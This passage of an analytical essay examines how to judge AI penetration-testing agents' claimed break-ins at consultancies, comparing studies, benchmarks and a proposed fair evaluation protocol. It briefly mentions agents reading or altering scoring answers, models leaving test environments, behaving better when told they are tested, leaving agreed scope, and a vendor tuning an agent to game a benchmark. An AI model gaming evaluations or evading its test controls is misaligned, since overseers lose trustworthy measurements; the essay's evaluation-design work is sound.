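Review also lets the target influence what is, in these cases, almost the only detailed public account. A company can ask the startup to remove embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. The startup may agree because it fears a lawsuit or hopes to win the company as a customer. Readers see only the final version, so they can't tell whether McKinsey corrected a technical error, softened a claim or removed a whole finding.

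A target that has reviewed a post does not necessarily accept its claims. The post that BCG had reviewed, for example, still said that the agent could reach the real names of BCG staff, although the firm called the data anonymised and public, according to Rankiteo. Either BCG did not object to that passage or CodeWall kept it despite an objection.

HackerOne publishes more transparently. According to an older HackerOne guide, *Is Public Disclosure Right For You?*, a published report shows by default the whole exchange between researcher and company, from first report to repair. The company keeps considerable control, since it can redact parts or publish only its own summary with a partial timeline, but readers can see which kind of account they have been given. CodeWall could do something similar by listing the factual changes each firm requested and describing any security-sensitive ones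 in general terms.

### Data seen or kept during the test

CodeWall's promise of minimal access covers what its agent read, but not what happened to the data afterwards. CodeWall sent BCG a "full evidence pack" and sent Bain a "full evidence dossier" through a secure link that Bain had supplied. None of the posts describes what was in the evidence, how long CodeWall kept its own copies or whether it deleted them.

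BCG's deletion rule covers only customer and user data. The Millennium Challenge Corporation requires researchers to delete any stored non-public data when they report the flaw. HackerOne tells researchers to leave other people's personal information out of reports. It also forbids them to include that information, or third parties' confidential information, when they publish after a company has failed to respond.

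Deletion is more complicated when an agent did the testing, because copies may remain in its session logs, the model provider's logs, or the memory it carries from one test to the next. In the BCG post, CodeWall quotes the agent calling the exposure one of the worst it had seen in a penetration test, and explains that the agent was recalling earlier work. CodeWall doesn't say whether this memory holds only methods and general impressions or also text from targets' databases. If it holds such text, deleting the evidence files would not remove everything.

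Deleting the data makes a claim harder for others to check, because an evaluator who can't repeat the attack needs preserved evidence. One solution is for the tester to give the original records to the owner, keep only a redacted copy and a hash of the originals, and delete the rest once the owner confirms receipt. The hash would later show whether the owner's copy had changed, without the tester keeping anyone's messages. This works only if the owner keeps the records and lets an evaluator see them.

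### What a publication should contain

To let outsiders judge the claim, the tester's account should give:

- the systems and actions that the owner had authorised, quoting the policy or contract the tester relied on;
- the access the agent had at the start and the permissions it gained, including whether anyone tested write access or only inferred it;
- the number of records the agent actually read, copied or changed, separately from the number it could have reached;
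- the evidence for each main claim, redacted where necessary, and the name of anyone outside the startup who checked it;
- what people did, from choosing the target to editing the report, including changes the target requested;
- unsuccessful runs, false findings and other companies where the same agent found nothing;
- what data the tester kept, who else received it, and when the tester deleted it, including from the agent's logs and memory;
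- what the tester sells, and any payment from or business relationship with the target.

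## Why results from different tests are hard to compare

CodeWall's posts suggest that its agent is better than the testers and scanners that missed the flaws at McKinsey, BCG and Bain. That comparison is fair only if both sides faced the same task under the same conditions. The conditions that matter most are the target, the tester's initial access, the time allowed, the budget, the model version, the amount of human help, the scoring rule and the number of attempts.

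Suppose an outside firm spent two weeks testing ten McKinsey systems, including Lilli, and CodeWall's agent later spent two hours on Lilli alone. The firm might have spent only a day on Lilli, and it might have tested an older version from inside the company's network. If the agent broke in, that would show that Lilli had a flaw the firm had not reported, but not which was the better tester.

### Professionals and agents on one network

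Lin and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison on a live system when they had ten professionals and seven agents, including their own ARTEMIS, test one university's computer science network. Outsiders could reach seven of its 12 subnets directly and the other five only through the university's private connection. The professionals had student-level accounts and worked from the same kind of virtual machine as the agents. Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but they scored only its first ten.

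Each flaw earned points for how hard it was to detect (*D*), how hard it was to exploit (*E*) and how severe it was (*W*, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one):

- if the tester exploited the flaw: *D* + *E* + *W*
- if the tester only verified that it existed: *D* − 0.2*E* + *W*

The table gives the results for four of the 15 entries that found anything, and for the three agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5 model.

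| Tester | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

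Nine of ARTEMIS's 11 submissions were valid (82%). It came second partly because of the scoring formula. It would have come third if the researchers had counted only valid findings or only complexity points. If they had counted only severity, it would still have come second, but Professional 4 would have won. The formula has no deduction for false reports, which took up the university's staff time. A deduction would have helped at least six of the ten professionals, because most of them submitted nothing invalid.

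Both the model and the program around it made a large difference to the results. The better version of ARTEMIS used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. The version that used only GPT-5 also submitted 11 findings, but only 55% were valid and it came seventh. GPT-5 did worse still in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and came last in CyAgent, a research agent. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and a third stalled while exploring the network. An account that names only the model or only the agent therefore omits much of what determined the result.

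On Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as many points as CyAgent, a gap the Cybench results would not have predicted.

The researchers also tested how much hints help by giving the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS five levels of hints about each of four flaws it had missed. It found an SQL injection only with the most detailed hints, and a flaw in an email server only with the three most detailed levels. A vendor can therefore make its agent seem much better at finding flaws than it is by telling it where to look and not disclosing this.

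Together the professionals found 49 flaws. Only two appeared in most people's reports, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The tester with the highest score found 13, about a quarter of the total. Competent testers therefore often miss flaws that others find, which weakens the argument CodeWall bases on the tests that missed the flaw at McKinsey. ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals' browsers would not open, but missed a critical flaw that 80% of the professionals found through a graphical interface.

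In this experiment, the university's staff approved some actions they would normally have blocked, and Professional 1 had scouted the network before receiving the virtual machine. The researchers say the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests, so the ranking could change in a second trial.

### What a single run misses

Nobody knows how many flaws the university network contained, so the ARTEMIS study can't show what share of them any tester missed. *From Controlled to the Wild*, by researchers at the security company Ethiack and the University of Notre Dame, measured that share on three deliberately vulnerable applications. Experts had listed 108 flaws in them: 60 in the largest, 28 in another and 20 in the smallest.

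The researchers tested two open-source agents, Strix and PentAGI, each with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. They also tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, for a total of nine set-ups. Each set-up ran three times on each application, starting with only the application's web address. A smaller model compared the agents' reports with the experts' list of flaws, and a matching step ensured that no flaw on it counted twice. When the researchers checked this method against 50 findings that experts had labelled, it misjudged about one.

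They scored each set-up mainly on two measures:

- recall = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws on the list
- precision = real flaws reported ÷ (real flaws reported + false alarms)

Every set-up missed many flaws. Claude Code did best overall, with a precision of about 81%. Strix with the same model raised fewer false alarms but found fewer flaws. Which is better depends on the customer. A small company with nobody to sort through false alarms might prefer Strix, while a bank with a large security team might prefer Claude Code.

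Repeated runs helped some agents much more than others. Over three runs, Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise. PentAGI with Sonnet also found more flaws, but it accumulated so many false alarms that its combined score fell below its average for a single run. This could happen to a hypothetical agent that reports 20 of 60 real flaws and ten false alarms in each of two runs. If 18 of the real flaws are the same both times but all the false alarms are different, the combined report has 22 real flaws and 20 false alarms. Recall rises from 33% to 37%, while precision falls from 67% to 52%.

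A count of findings means little unless the vendor also gives the number of runs and false alarms. CodeWall documented 27 findings at McKinsey but has published neither figure.

The study has its own weaknesses. If an agent finds a real flaw missing from the experts' list, the finding counts as a false alarm until an expert adds the flaw. The study also used only three runs. PentAGI's combined measure of precision and recall was 12% better than Strix's when both used Sonnet, but even this large gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ethiack also has a commercial interest, since it has its own agent, Hackian. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* describes running Hackian through the same protocol as its competitors. Ethiack has published the list of flaws and the code, so others can repeat the work.

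### One target, 400 runs

Most studies run each model between one and ten times. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same server. The server had a web shop vulnerable to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file store that anyone could open. A run counted as a full success if the model got into all three.

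Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder, a small model that ran on a local machine, in 25. Claude's result needs a correction because Anthropic's service was overloaded while Erdem was collecting the data, and the errors cut short 39 of Claude's runs. The other 61 all succeeded, so Claude may have been the most reliable of the four at this task, although the table of results puts it well behind Gemini. An earlier draft of the paper counted the errors as refusals on safety grounds.

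Other conditions also differed by accident. Erdem meant to run all the models at the same "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is, but Claude ran at a higher one. The local model could see its whole conversation, while the others could see only about the last five exchanges. The ranking of the models also depends on what is measured. Gemini read the passwords in the stolen files in only two runs, compared with 60 for the local model.

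For a model that succeeds half the time, a hundred runs still leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and ten runs leave about 26. A test with only ten runs of each model could easily have ranked GPT-4o-mini above Claude.

Newer models have overtaken those used in all three experiments. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, Erdem used small or older models, and even Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have successors. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 and then GPT-5.5 in an otherwise unchanged set-up, and scores rose substantially. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that models such as GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview were outpacing the available tests. The human scores in the ARTEMIS study are therefore a poor guide to how today's agents compare with professionals.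 The experiments are still good evidence of how much a result depends on test conditions.

### The attempts nobody publishes

A company that publishes only its successes leaves out the number of targets it tried, which a reader needs in order to work out a success rate. Suppose an agent breaks into 5% of the companies it attacks, and its owner tries 60. On average it will have three successes, and the probability of at least three is:

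P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − Σ (k = 0 to 2) C(60, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(60 − *k*) ≈ 0.58

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* companies from 60. An agent that breaks into half its targets and tries only six has about a 66% chance of at least three successes. Both owners could publish three impressive posts, and a reader would have no way of telling which agent was ten times better.

Bounty records have a milder version of this problem. XBOW's count of about 1,060 reports includes those that companies rejected, but leaves out companies where its agent found nothing to report. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) uses the same number for attacks in its title, but the post describes 1,060 submitted vulnerabilities. The targets are also a selected group, because some bounty programmes ban automated testing. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026),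 by the developers of pwnkit, another testing agent, examined 590 HackerOne programmes and found that 131 banned it and only two explicitly allowed it.

CodeWall's consulting series is better evidence than three unrelated successes, because the "Big Three" were a recognised group long before CodeWall existed. If the attempts were independent, an agent with a 5% success rate would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of breaking into all three. It would need a success rate of about 37% to have a 1 in 20 chance.

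However, CodeWall didn't announce beforehand that it would test McKinsey, BCG and Bain. If the agent had failed at McKinsey, CodeWall could have moved on to the largest banks or law firms and never mentioned McKinsey. A fairer calculation leaves out McKinsey and counts only the two firms that followed. An agent would need a success rate of about 22% to have one chance in 20 of breaking into both. Even this assumes that CodeWall would have reported a failure at BCG or Bain.

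The attempts were also not independent, because CodeWall expected BCG and Bain to have made mistakes like McKinsey's. The series therefore suggests that the agent was good at finding flaws in large consultancies' new data and AI platforms in early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about how the agent would do against hospitals or banks, and it doesn't show how many runs the agent needed at each firm.

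### A fair baseline

CodeWall's only published baseline is the ZAP scan that missed Lilli's SQL injection. A scanner's results depend heavily on its settings and on whether the operator supplies the list of endpoints, neither of which CodeWall has published. Even a well-configured ZAP would be a weak baseline, because it sends prepared tests, while any competent person or agent can follow up an odd error message. This one result shows that CodeWall's agent found something a free scanner missed, but not that the agent is better than its competitors.

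The most important comparison for a startup's agent may be with an ordinary coding assistant. Dos Santos notes that the same model can score tens of percentage points higher in one agent than in another, so some agents clearly add something. To measure how much, Dhakal and colleagues ran three general coding assistants on XBOW's 104 public web exercises. All three used GPT-5, with a limit of $0.75 per exercise, and each attempted the full set twice.

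| Assistant | Solved in first pass | Solved in second pass | Solved in at least one | Solved in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |

Special security instructions did not improve Codex's score. Purpose-built testing agents scored higher than a plain assistant with a similar model, but by less than their headline scores suggest. The table also shows how much a vendor's score can depend on what it chooses to report. Codex solved 70 of 104 exercises in each pass and 81 when the passes are combined, so a vendor could accurately report either number.

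To show how much its agent's design adds, CodeWall would need to run the agent and a plain assistant on a copy of Lilli as it was before the repairs, giving both the same model, time and starting information. Only McKinsey could provide that copy.

### One benchmark, many versions

Public benchmarks should make comparison easy, since everyone can run the same exercises. The best-known one for web testing is the XBOW suite, which Dhakal and colleagues used. Each exercise is a small web application with a hidden flag. According to *Mako* (2026), which describes another testing agent, the suite has 45 easy exercises, 51 of medium difficulty and only eight hard ones. XBOW had professional testing firms write the suite, then gave it to five human testers. The best of them solved 85% of the exercises in 40 hours, and XBOW's agent matched that score in 28 minutes.

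The best scores have now reached the maximum. Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* reports that its agent solved all 104 exercises without seeing any source code. Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* reports 103. A difference of one exercise can't show which agent is better. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered such benchmarks "totally saturated".

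Scores on the same suite may come from different versions of the test. Shannon's *benchmark results* give a score of 100 out of 104, but Shannon's agent could read each application's source code, and its developers had removed hints from the exercises. Reading the source code makes some flaws far easier to find, while removing hints makes the exercises harder, so that score can't be compared directly with the 85% from XBOW's testers. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) adds that 39 of the exercises no longer build in their original form. Anyone who reports a score on the full suite today must have repaired those exercises, and two teams may have repaired them in different ways.

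Models may also have been trained on the answers. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* notes that XBOW does not publish official solutions, to keep them out of newer models' training data. But other people can publish solutions, and Shannon's agent logs, which amount to worked solutions, are public. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag in every run, so a model could not reproduce the flag from its training data. A model trained on a write-up of an exercise could still use it to find the vulnerable page and exploit it.

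A vendor can also tune its agent to the exercises. Cobalt, which sells both human and automated tests, says it built a special version of its agent to reach a score of 103. As the score rose, the agent got worse on real applications, and Cobalt shelved that version. Cobalt gives no figures for the decline, and the story suits a company that sells human expertise alongside its agent. But a vendor has little reason to invent a story in which it gamed a benchmark, so Cobalt's account is fairly good evidence that this kind of tuning can make an agent worse at real work.

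The XBOW exercises can still be useful with a different scoring rule. One of them was the smallest application in *From Controlled to the Wild*. Under XBOW's scoring, an agent only has to find one flag, but experts found 20 flaws in the application, and agents raised many false alarms on it. An agent with a perfect score on the suite could therefore miss most of what a customer would want to know.

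### Settling the rules before the run

The Cloud Security Alliance's APAS standard includes rules against several of these problems. For its higher grades, the vendor has to fix the number of runs and the rule for combining their results before the test begins. The declared rule may count a finding if it appeared in any run, in most runs or in all of them. The evaluator confirms that the vendor fixed both in advance, and the evidence has to include the outcome of every run.

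Codex's result on the XBOW exercises would be 81 under an any-run rule and 59 under an all-run rule. The alliance also requires a measure of how much the results vary, and suggests the Jaccard index, the number of findings that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in either. Codex's index is 59 ÷ 81, or about 0.73, compared with 0.66 for OpenCode and 0.60 for Pi, so Codex was the most consistent of the three as well as the most successful.

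The standard also requires the evaluator to keep the answers and the scoring system where the agent can't read or change them. If the agent gains access to the answers or submits its own score, the vendor's claim is void. This is a practical concern because several laboratories' models have left their test environments. The evaluator must also compare runs in which the agent is told it is being tested with runs in which it isn't told, in case it behaves better when it knows.

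A vendor that changes its agent's model, instructions or tools also needs a new evaluation, because buyers would otherwise be relying on a result from a different product. This will be expensive for companies that change models every few weeks.

### A protocol for comparing two vendors

Two vendors could make their claims comparable by agreeing to a joint test run by an evaluator with no financial tie to either. The evaluator would fix the eight conditions as follows.

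| Condition | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Target | Builds 12 private systems with a chat page, an API, a document store and a database, and lists their flaws |
| Starting access | Gives both agents the same web address and the same ordinary user account |
| Time | Allows ten hours for each run, and runs both agents in the same week |
| Budget | Sets one limit on model usage, and reports what each run cost |
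| Model version | Records the model, instructions and tools, and forbids changes until the test ends |
| Human help | Allows people to intervene only for safety, and logs every message to the agent |
| Scoring rule | Publishes the measures and their order of importance before the first run |
| Attempts | Gives each agent eight runs on each system, and wipes its memory between runs |

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference a buyer cares about. To distinguish an agent that succeeds in 50% of runs from one that succeeds in 70%, an evaluator needs about 93 runs per vendor, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Eight runs on each of 12 systems make 96. Runs on the same system tend to succeed or fail together, so an evaluator that can afford more should add systems before adding runs per system. The GPT-5 version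 of ARTEMIS used $291 of model time in 16 hours, and 96 runs at that price would cost about $28,000 per vendor.

Both agents should run in the same week because companies that host models sometimes change them without notice, and because an outage like the one in Erdem's experiment can affect one vendor but not the other. The evaluator should repeat any run that an outage cuts short and report how many it repeated.

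Three of the 12 systems should have no serious flaws. Any break-in an agent reports on those three is a false alarm, which the evaluator can count without any dispute about severity. On the other nine, the evaluator should reproduce each reported flaw without relying on the agent's account, then publish recall, precision and the number of critical flaws found. If an agent finds a real flaw that isn't on the list, the evaluator should add it and rescore both vendors. The evaluator should also count attempts to leave the agreed scope and disqualify any agent that succeeds.

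The evaluator should also test the same 12 systems with a plain coding assistant running each vendor's model, a well-configured scanner, and at least two professional testers given the same ten hours. The assistant's results would show how much of each vendor's result comes from the model, and the professionals' results would let buyers compare the products with the service they already pay for. Both vendors should agree in writing that the evaluator will publish every run, whoever wins. After the test, the evaluator should retire the systems, because later models may learn from the published results.

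Vendors that publish break-ins at real companies could also register their attempts with an independent organisation. Before each authorised test, the vendor would give the organisation the date and the target's name, which would be kept secret. Once a year the organisation would publish how many companies the vendor had tried to break into and how many it had got into, without naming those where it failed. A vendor could cheat by running a private trial first and registering only the promising targets. The organisation could make that harder by checking the register against the vendor's bills for model usage.
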